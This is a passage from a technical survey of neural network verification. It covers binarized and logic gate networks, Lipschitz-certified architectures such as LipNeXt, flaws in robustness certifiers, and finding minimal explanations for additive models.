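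The claim fails on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the best binarized network reached 30.49% and the best ReLU network reached 45.93%. The gap was about 20 points between the small networks and 11 between the large ones. Clean accuracy was also about 14 points lower for the binarized network. Elsewhere the claim is fair for the better network of each kind, but network by network, the binarized version won only two of the eight comparisons. In both, the verifier ran out of time on some queries about the ReLU network (24% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10), and these timeouts were enough to account for the whole difference.

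EEV took between 0.015 and 0.18 seconds on average to build and solve a query. That is 338 to 2,441 times as fast as the verification of ReLU networks, but Jia and Rinard took the ReLU times from the 2018 paper and did not rerun those tests on their own machine.

Part of the gain in speed and robustness probably comes from EEV rounding its input. It rounds each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, which is 0.61 for MNIST on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving at most three shades of grey. A black pixel raised by 0.3 still rounds to black, so an attacker limited to changes of that size cannot affect the black background that makes up most of a digit image. The ReLU networks take unrounded pixels as input, and the comparison does not separate the effect of rounding the input from that of binarizing the weights.

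EEV compares less favourably with certified training. Interval bounds alone certified 91.8% of MNIST images at 0.3 on Gowal and colleagues' much larger network, compared with 77.6% for EEV. The main reasons to binarize are therefore exact arithmetic and the range of questions that logic can express. For example, Jia and Rinard verified a pair of networks that rejects an image unless both agree on its class. An attacker could make both networks choose the same wrong class on 17.2% of MNIST images at 0.3, and could fool the better network alone on 22.4%. A query took 0.003 seconds.

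### What stays hard

Verifying binarized networks is still hard in the worst case. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, the proof builds logic gates from neurons, but here each gate needs only one neuron. For example, with values of +1 and −1, the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2 computes "or", because the sum is negative only when all three inputs are −1.

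But the difficulty of verification can depend greatly on which inputs are allowed. Goyal and Dutta consider an attacker who covers a rectangle of the image. If each covered pixel can take its own value, the problem is again NP-complete. If the whole rectangle has one colour c, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Each first-layer neuron's weighted input is then a linear function of c, so the neuron switches at most once as c increases. Later layers can change only when a first-layer neuron does. With 100 first-layer neurons, a verifier needs to test at most 201 colours for each position of the rectangle: the 100 colours at which neurons switch, and one colour from each of the 101 gaps between or beyond them.

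Many deployed networks are quantized, which puts them between binary and real-valued networks. They store weights and activations as small whole numbers, often with 8 bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying them is PSPACE-hard when the property can be any formula in a particular bit-string logic. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. The property language seems to matter as much as the network, since *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) uses a bit-string logic whose satisfiability problem is only NP-complete. Engineers should verify a network after quantizing it, because the quantized version can lose properties that the original had.

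SAT solvers also need discrete inputs, which is why EEV rounds the pixels. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) avoids rounding by writing the sign function a = sign(b) as two polynomial conditions, a² = 1 and ab ≥ 0. It then relaxes the problem to a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. The resulting bounds were up to 55% more accurate than those from linear relaxations. Verification was on average 4.5 times as fast when the change to each pixel was limited separately, and 11.4 times as fast when the Euclidean length of the whole change was limited. However, the method is incomplete. The weakness of linear relaxations on sign functions may also help explain why general-purpose verifiers proved nothing about the binarized traffic-sign networks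 in the 2026 competition.

### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

A SAT solver starts a new search for every query. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) instead does the difficult computation once, converting the network into a structure that can be used to answer many later queries quickly. The networks have binary inputs and activations, but their weights can be any numbers.

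The simplest such structure is an ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that asks about the features in a fixed order and merges identical branches. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Either A or B is enough for the neuron if C is 0, but it needs both if C is 1. The diagram tests A, B and C in turn and contains no other information about the weights.

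For a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights, the best general bound on the size of the diagram is about 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, the bound is about n·W nodes, where W is the sum of their absolute values. This is because only the running total matters after each input is checked, and whole-number weights allow few different totals. For 100 inputs with weights of ±1 and a threshold of at most 100, the bound falls from about 10¹⁵ nodes to about 20,000. Shi and colleagues scale and truncate real weights to get this smaller bound, which loses some of the weights' precision.

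They then connect the neurons into one circuit and compile it, gate by gate, into a sentential decision diagram, which is related to the ordered decision diagram but more compact. Combining two diagrams can take time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a network with many neurons may still produce an enormous diagram.

Once the diagram exists, a program can count all the inputs that lead to a given decision in time proportional to the diagram's size. If the diagram is ordered, the program can also find the smallest number of features that must flip to change a decision, a problem that is coNP-complete for a general Boolean function. To check whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision, the program fixes those features and checks whether the diagram can still reach the other answer. The greedy search for a subset-minimal explanation then needs one quick pass through the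 diagram per feature instead of one hard verification query.

Shi and colleagues used the method to compare two networks trained on the same handwritten digits. Both were very accurate, but their robustness differed greatly when averaged over all possible binary images. Most of those images look nothing like digits, so the average may not reflect robustness on real digits.

Their compilation of neurons scaled to hundreds of features, up from dozens in earlier work, but that is still small for a neural network. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) reports the same limit for older methods, including one that learns a decision diagram by querying the network. Compilation suits small classifiers when many decisions need explaining, because the heavy computation is done only once.

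### Networks made of logic gates

The hidden layers of a logic gate network consist of gates with two inputs each, whereas a binarized neuron counts over many inputs. Each gate computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two bits, such as "and" or "exclusive or". Designers fix the connections at random before training, and training only chooses which function each gate computes.

To choose each node's gate by gradient descent, training replaces the gate with a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates and lets the signals take values between 0 and 1. An "and" gate with inputs a and b, for example, can become the product ab. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The output bits form one block per class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most ones. Gates are simple to encode in a SAT formula (an "and" gate needs only three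 clauses), so only the output layer requires counting.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used this simplicity to prove global properties, which cover every possible input instead of a small region around one image. They define the network's confidence as the winning class's share of all the ones in the output. A network is globally robust above a confidence κ if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ that are close enough,

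confidence at x > κ implies that x and x′ get the same class.

For fairness, the two inputs must differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. The formula contains two copies of the network, and a standard SAT solver looks for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. Repeating the query with different values of κ finds the lowest confidence at which the guarantee holds, to within 0.05.

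They tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tables of credit, income, law school and criminal justice records. Each table had 7 to 16 features, and they divided numerical features into at most 20 ranges. For gender and ethnicity, the whole search for κ finished within the eight-hour limit on every dataset except German Credit, where it mostly failed above 100 gates per layer. Single fairness queries on one of the largest criminal justice models took less than 10 seconds.

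Kresse and colleagues' results suggest that making a network faster to verify can slightly reduce its accuracy. On the Adult income data, a network with 300 gates in each earlier layer and 150 in the output layer was 82.6% accurate. Reversing those sizes raised accuracy to 83.4% but made verification much slower, because the larger output layer needs more counting. Kresse and colleagues report that almost all of their networks were at least as accurate as the conventional ones that Athavale and colleagues had verified for similar properties in 2024.

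If κ is high, these guarantees may not cover any decisions. On the Adult data, when numerical features could move by four or five ranges, no input reached the confidence at which the network was robust. Anyone who reports a global guarantee should check for this, as Kresse and colleagues did. The fairness guarantee rules out a direct effect of the sensitive attribute, but not an indirect one through a correlated feature such as occupation.

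These networks are tiny compared with image classifiers. Petersen and colleagues trained logic gate networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2022 and 2024. In 2024, Benamira and colleagues verified local robustness for a related design built from small truth tables. Kresse and colleagues leave proving global properties of image classifiers to future work. Such proofs would be much harder because the solver would have to search over pairs of images instead of pairs of records with at most 16 features.

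## Limiting how fast a network's output can change

Binary weights and logic gates shorten a solver's search, while a bound on the network's sensitivity replaces the search with a division.

### The certificate

Take a classifier with two classes that outputs a single number f(x) and decides by its sign. Suppose its Lipschitz constant is at most K, so that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

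The norm ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all features. To change the decision, an attacker has to move the output from f(x) to zero, which requires an input change of length at least |f(x)|/K. If f(x) = 0.6 and K = 2, no change shorter than 0.3 can alter the decision.

With several classes, let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The lead of one class over another shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 · L times the length of the input change. The safe radius is therefore

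(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

For scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 and L = 1, the radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. The simpler 2Lε rule given earlier guarantees a radius of only 0.35.

A large lead means little unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to remove it. On the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34.

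### Why multiplying layer bounds gives too large a constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. An easier alternative is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and the constant of a weight matrix W is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor.

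A semidefinite program covering all the layers together gives a tighter bound than the product of the layers' spectral norms. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that the computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons. They also prove that splitting the program into a separate problem for each layer gives the square of each layer's spectral norm, so the bound is again the product of those norms.

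Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, which means it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 stays exact for any number of layers. ReLUs would make the bound inexact because they set negative values to zero, which shortens vectors. Many designs therefore use MinMax, which only reorders values within pairs, putting the larger one first.

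### Earlier designs

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalize the distance between WᵀW and the identity, where W is a layer's weight matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced globally robust networks, which keep ordinary weights and estimate their spectral norms during training to calculate a Lipschitz bound L. They add an artificial class whose score is the second-highest score plus √2 · L · ε. This class scores highest whenever the bound cannot certify the prediction at radius ε, so the usual classification loss trains the network to be certifiable.

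Other researchers built orthogonality into the layers. Trockman and Kolter (2021) used the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). To apply it to convolutions, they had to compute Fourier transforms in every layer. Singla and Feizi's SOC layers (2021) use a matrix exponential instead. Prach and Lampert's "almost-orthogonal" layers, or AOL (2022), rescale a freely trained matrix so that its spectral norm never exceeds 1. Later networks such as LiResNet and BRONet combined these ideas with larger architectures. *Orthogonium* (2026) provides many of these layers in a PyTorch library.

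### How LipNeXt works

These constructions add computation to every training step, which made large networks impractical. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed much of it and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Their network is a stack of blocks, usually 32. Each block takes a grid X of image positions with C channels per position and computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

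where R and M are orthogonal C × C matrices, S shifts some channels sideways, p is a learned number for each position, b is a bias, and σ is the activation function.

**Orthogonal updates.** An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to R, so R is no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies R by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A computed from the gradient. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation, so R stays orthogonal. The exact exponential is slow to compute, but learning rates near 0.001 keep A small, so I + A + A²/2 is usually accurate enough. For a rotation of 0.01 radians in a plane, this approximation lengthens a vector by about a billionth. The program adds further terms when A is larger, and once per epoch it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so that errors don't build up. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell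 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

**Shifts instead of convolutions.** Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1. Such a convolution just moves the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore moves one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. The matrix R mixes the channels first, so that different blocks shift different combinations. Because the edges wrap around, the network also needs the position numbers p to mark locations in the image. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

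The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This preserves the length of every vector and never increases the distance between two vectors. It can reduce that distance, since 1 and −1 both become 1. If it never did, the network would be linear.

The network ends with a pooling step that reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. The resulting vector has the same Euclidean norm as the full grid, and the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

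### Results on small images

The table compares designs on CIFAR-10 without extra training data. The radii are Euclidean, so the figures are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 results in earlier sections, where the limit on change applies to each pixel separately.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
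| SOC | 27 | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 1,024 channels | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2,048 channels | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt matches BRONet's clean accuracy and has a clear advantage only at the larger radius. Making the network four times as large raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. When Hu and colleagues made it larger still, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a large network becomes robust on a small set of training images but less so on new ones.

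More training data helped. With extra images from a generative model, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A network with BRONet's layers reached 87.2% and 78.3%, also with generated data. But the benefit grows slowly with the amount of data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy.

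### ImageNet and the gap to ordinary classifiers

ImageNet has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
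| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

LipNeXt's advantage is large at radius 1, but at 36/255 it certified only 0.5 points more than BRONet with generated images, and it used about 23 times as many parameters. Radius 1 is a common choice in research on randomized smoothing, a rival method that takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of each image. The guarantee from randomized smoothing has a small probability of being wrong, whereas a Lipschitz certificate does not depend on chance.

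Hu and colleagues tested the effect of network size on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping sooner. At 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then dipped to 26.8% with 128. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

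The best clean accuracy, 57.0%, is close to the 56.5% that *MAPS* (2026) lists for AlexNet, a network from 2012. *MAPS* lists ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, at 76.1%. *CoCAViT* (2025) reports 84.0% for a network with 28 million parameters trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, reached 89.3% with two billion parameters, but they first trained on billions of images from Facebook and Instagram. CoCAViT is the fairer comparison because it used no extra data. Measured against it, the gap in clean accuracy is 27 points at radius 36/255 and 43 points at radius 1. Going from one to two billion parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy by only about one point at either radius, so adding parameters alone is unlikely to close the gap.

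### Choosing the constant during training

Most designs fix L at 1, but this is only a convention. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the lead and L by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. The choice still affects training, because the classification loss depends on the size of the scores. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained otherwise identical CIFAR-10 networks with different constants:

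| L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Setting L = 4 beat L = 1 on every measure. Other designs get a similar effect by rescaling the scores inside the loss. The last row also shows that a certificate can be very loose. A strong attack at radius 0.5 left about a third of the images correctly classified, but the certificate covered fewer than 1% at the much smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). An ordinary network in the same study had 93.0% accuracy on clean images and 0.3% under the same attack.

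LiST adjusts L automatically. After each epoch, it finds the number T such that dividing the scores by T makes the network's confidence match its accuracy on held-out images. It then divides L by T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1, so L shrinks. Starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same final value, about 35, with 86.6% clean and 34.5% certified accuracy.

Users who want more robustness can make the loss require a larger lead, which gave 76.9% clean and 63.1% certified accuracy. Fixing L at 4 does about as well on both. LiST's main advantage is calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.2 points, compared with 13.5 points for L = 4.

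### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. It also covers only small changes to the input. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.65 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. A radius of 1 allows about the same change per value on a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Shifting a photograph by one pixel usually produces a much larger change.

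The method also doesn't extend easily to transformers. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the output can change faster and faster as the input's values grow, with no upper limit, like the slope of x². Replacing the dot product used to compute the weights with a squared distance gives a finite bound, but the bound gets worse for longer inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

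Mistakes in the certifying program are a more immediate danger. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several in the published code for globally robust networks. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The code then greatly underestimated how fast the network's output could change, and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

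Even without such bugs, power iteration, the usual way of estimating a spectral norm, is unsafe. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of that. For a 100 × 100 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the estimate is 10 at the start, 1.075 after five rounds and 1.002 after ten.

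The certifier was written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and its code was proved correct. On an MNIST network at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified code. But the networks were small and fully connected, and the one for CIFAR-10 had only 57.7% clean accuracy.

That proof still ignores rounding in the network itself, and Murray showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that an attacker who controls the weights can exploit this. Adding huge biases that cancel in exact arithmetic left the MNIST network 98.33% accurate but magnified its rounding errors about a million times. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images as robust, and a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. The search also refuted 7.9% of the certificates for the corresponding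 CIFAR-10 network, but it refuted none for the unmodified networks at the standard radii.

To correct for rounding error, Murray subtracts a proven bound on it from the lead before certifying. In 32-bit arithmetic, this lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual errors with a more precise run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

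Rounding error matters for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues trained in a 16-bit format. Each block multiplies by three matrices that should be orthogonal. If rounding left each matrix with a norm of 1.001, the Lipschitz constant for 32 blocks could be as high as 1.10 instead of 1, and the certified radii could be about 10% too large. An engineer can guard against this error by computing an upper bound on the norm of every stored matrix after training and using the product of these bounds as L. Rounding while the network runs needs a separate allowance.

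## Choosing an architecture whose smallest explanations can be found

The methods described so far make each verification query faster. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation of a decision can take exponentially many queries, so faster queries help only in small networks. An additive model needs fewer queries because no feature can change the effect of another.

### How an additive model makes ranking possible

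Agarwal and colleagues introduced the neural additive model (NAM) in 2021. It computes

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that reads one feature and β₀ is a constant. With two classes, the sign of f(x) gives the decision. People usually choose a NAM because they can plot each fᵢ as a curve. The curve can have any shape, but the effect of income, for example, cannot depend on age.

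Suppose the score f(x) is positive and each feature may move by up to ε. The most that feature i can take away from the score is

Δᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − min fᵢ(x̃ᵢ), over all x̃ᵢ with |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

These losses add up, so a set S is sufficient exactly when the losses of all features outside S total no more than the score. This requires a separate limit on how much each feature can change, as in all the experiments below. With a single limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the features could not all reach their worst values together.

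Suppose the score is 5 and varying features A, B, C and D can lower it by at most 4, 3, 1 and 0.5 respectively. If B, C and D all vary, the score falls by at most 4.5 and stays positive. If A varies too, the score can fall by 8.5 and become negative. Fixing A alone is therefore sufficient to keep the score positive.

Bassan and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for NAMs, where computing the exact losses may take too long:

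1. For each feature separately, use a verifier to get a lower and an upper bound on Δᵢ.
2. Halve each interval by asking the verifier whether the minimum of fᵢ lies above the midpoint. Repeat until no two features' intervals overlap.
3. Sort the features by loss, largest first.
4. Ask the verifier whether fixing the first half of the list is sufficient. If it is, try a shorter list, and if not, a longer one. Keep halving until one length remains.

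The sort needs only the order of the losses. For example, if A's loss lies between 3.5 and 4.5 and B's between 2.5 and 3.4, A comes first. The queries in steps 1 and 2 are about networks with a single input and can run in parallel. Step 4 queries the whole model, but only about log₂ n times for n features, or five times for 23 features. In the example, it finds that {A, B} is sufficient, then that {A} is sufficient, and then that the empty set is not.

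A swapping argument proves that the result is the smallest explanation. If a sufficient set contains feature i but not feature j, and j has the larger loss, then fixing j and letting i vary lowers the total possible loss by Δⱼ − Δᵢ, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeated swaps turn any sufficient set of k features into the k features with the largest losses. If those k features are not sufficient, no other set of k features can be. The search by halving also works, because adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so the list changes from insufficient to sufficient only once as it gets longer.

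With more than two classes, the winning class's lead over any one rival is still additive, so the algorithm can explain why it beats that rival. But the order of the features may differ between rivals, so the swapping argument does not cover all rivals at once.

### What additivity leaves hard

Each query can still be hard, even for a network with one input. Its number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with its depth. Bassan and colleagues construct such a network in which the binary digits of the input represent a list of true-or-false choices. Finding the network's minimum output is then as hard as finding the choices that satisfy the most clauses of a logical formula.

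*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the smallest explanation of an additive model can be found in polynomial time if each feature has only a fixed number of possible values. A program can try every value, whatever the component functions are. With continuous features, the problem still takes polynomial time if the components are cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, but it is coNP-hard if they are neural networks or boosted trees. An engineer whose data fit splines well enough therefore doesn't need a verifier.

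Additivity also helps with only some kinds of explanation. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over all subsets of the others. Computing them exactly for a classifier is #P-complete for every type of additive model that Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz studied. Most computer scientists consider this harder than finding the smallest explanation of an unrestricted network. Deciding whether a feature ever affects a decision is coNP-complete even when each feature has few values, because some unusual combination of the other features may bring the score close to zero.

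In practice, Bassan and colleagues often needed only three one-input queries per feature, partly because a counterexample from the verifier immediately tightens the bound. Nearly equal losses take longer to separate. In a test with two almost identical components, sorting took 7.6 seconds when they differed by 0.1 and 36.6 seconds when they differed by 0.0000001.

### Results on plain NAMs

Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the greedy search, which drops one feature at a time. They ran the greedy search both in the dataset's feature order and starting with the features that affect the output least. The table gives averages over 50 inputs per dataset. The HELOC dataset contains applications for home-equity credit. The radius was 0.5 on normalised features, or 0.01 for Breast Cancer, and the time limit was 600 seconds.

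| Dataset (features) | Size: NAM algorithm | Size: greedy, listed order | Size: greedy, by sensitivity | Seconds: NAM algorithm | Seconds: greedy, listed order | Seconds: greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (30) | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 36 | 635 | 637 |
| CREDIT (20) | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 133 | 474 | 408 |
| HELOC (23) | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 146 | 250 |

On HELOC, the algorithm took more than twice as long as the simplest greedy search, but its explanations were about a third of the size. Sorting probably took most of that time, because the algorithm has to separate the losses of 23 features before it can start searching. On CREDIT, greedy search in a good order found explanations that were almost as small, so the algorithm's main advantage there was speed. The average greedy search times on Breast Cancer exceed the time limit, which suggests that most of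 those searches stopped early and would have found smaller explanations if they had finished.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per input and gave smaller explanations, with 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on HELOC. But when α,β-CROWN checked them, only 31% of the CREDIT explanations and 25% of the HELOC ones were sufficient. Sampling can miss the lowest point of a curve, which makes a feature look safer than it is. A thousand points cover the range of one feature finely, though, so many of the errors probably came from the later step, where many features vary at once. Sampling each curve separately and adding up the lowest values might do much better, but it still would not guarantee that an explanation is sufficient.

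### Why interactions bring the hardness back

Many predictions depend on combinations of features. An any-order NAM allows this by adding up components that each read a small set of features T:

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T)

Its order is the size of the largest such set, so a plain NAM has order 1.

Ranking can fail as soon as two features interact. For example, when four features are each 0 or 1 and the score is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − 0.5, the input where all four are 1 scores 1.5. Letting any single feature vary can lower the score by 1, so all four are equally important by this measure. No ranking of single features can distinguish the pair x₁ and x₂ from the pair x₁ and x₃. Yet fixing the first pair is sufficient, because the score stays at 0.5 or above, while fixing the second is not, because the score can fall to −0.5.

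To prove that the full hardness returns at some fixed order, Refaeli and colleagues translate a logical formula into components, one for each term. The proof as written has a gap, because it limits every term to a fixed number of variables but also requires one term to contain all the variables. Only formulas of a fixed size meet both conditions, and those are easy.

The theorem is still true, and components with three features are enough. The standard hard problem at this level is to decide whether some setting of the variables y makes a formula true for every setting of the variables z. Each y gets two features, both equal to 1 in the input, and the score drops by a large penalty if both become 0. Any sufficient explanation must therefore fix at least one feature of each pair. If the explanation can contain only one feature per pair, its choice of features encodes a true-or-false setting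 of y and leaves every z free. Each of the other components checks one term of the formula and uses at most three features. The explanation is sufficient exactly when its setting of y makes the formula true for every z.

### Two ways to make the search tractable again

Refaeli and colleagues' first remedy is to require a stronger guarantee. Under ordinary sufficiency, a feature that varies has the same value in every component of the model. Under strong sufficiency, the feature can take a different value in each component, and the decision must stay the same for every combination of these values.

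In the paper's example, three features are each 0 or 1, the input is (1, 0, 1), and only x₂ varies. One component takes x₁ and x₂, and outputs −2 if x₂ = 0 and 3 if x₂ = 1. The other takes x₂ and x₃, and outputs 3 if x₂ = 0 and −2 if x₂ = 1. The outputs add up to a score of 1 either way, so fixing x₁ and x₃ is sufficient. But if the first component uses x₂ = 0 while the second uses x₂ = 1, the score is −4, so the same set is not strongly sufficient.

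A strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, because it covers the case where the components agree on every value. The smallest strongly sufficient set may be larger than necessary, as the example suggests. In return, the losses add up again, over components instead of features. In the example, the first component cannot lose anything and the second can lose 5, so the total loss can exceed the score of 1.

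A mixed-integer program then searches for the smallest set of features. It has one yes-or-no variable for each feature, and one for each combination of features that could vary within a component. Since the verifier gives only bounds on the losses, Refaeli and colleagues solve the program twice, once with the lower bounds and once with the upper. If both solutions contain the same number of features, the one from the upper bounds is the smallest strongly sufficient explanation. Otherwise the verifier halves the intervals and the program runs again. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the model, but each round still requires solving NP-hard problems.

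The other remedy keeps ordinary sufficiency but restricts the model by merging components that share a feature until no two groups overlap. In the three-feature example, both components use x₂, so all three features form one group. x₂ has a single value again, and the program correctly accepts x₁ and x₃ as an explanation. In the four-feature example, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} are already separate groups. Each can lose at most 1, so the program lets one group vary and fixes the other.

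This works only if the groups stay small, because a group of s features has 2ˢ subsets that could vary. If pairs link 20 features in a chain, all 20 merge into a single group with about a million subsets. A designer therefore has to limit both how many features each component takes as input and how much the components overlap.

### Results with interactions

Refaeli and colleagues tested both remedies on nine tabular datasets at a radius of 0.1. They trained models with a component for every pair of features for strong sufficiency, and models with fewer pairs for separate groups. Each cell compares their method with whichever of two greedy searches did better on that cell's measure. Sizes are percentages of all features.

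| Dataset | Strong sufficiency: size | Strong sufficiency: seconds | Separate groups: size | Separate groups: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7 vs 45.2 | 63 vs 2,200 | 19.5 vs 23.7 | 867 vs 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 vs 36.3 | 61 vs 1,137 | 23.5 vs 29.1 | 243 vs 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 vs 2.7 | 127 vs 3,082 | 1.6 vs 1.7 | 46 vs 166 |
| California Housing | 19.7 vs 16.0 | 72 vs 18 | 15.7 vs 15.8 | 50 vs 10 |
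| COMPAS | 50.6 vs 39.9 | 26 vs 1,806 | 19.7 vs 23.7 | 40 vs 168 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 vs 9.8 | 38 vs 142 | 8.8 vs 9.7 | 69 vs 59 |
| German Credit | 64.9 vs 73.9 | 137 vs 3,550 | 31.3 vs 54.8 | 216 vs 1,620 |
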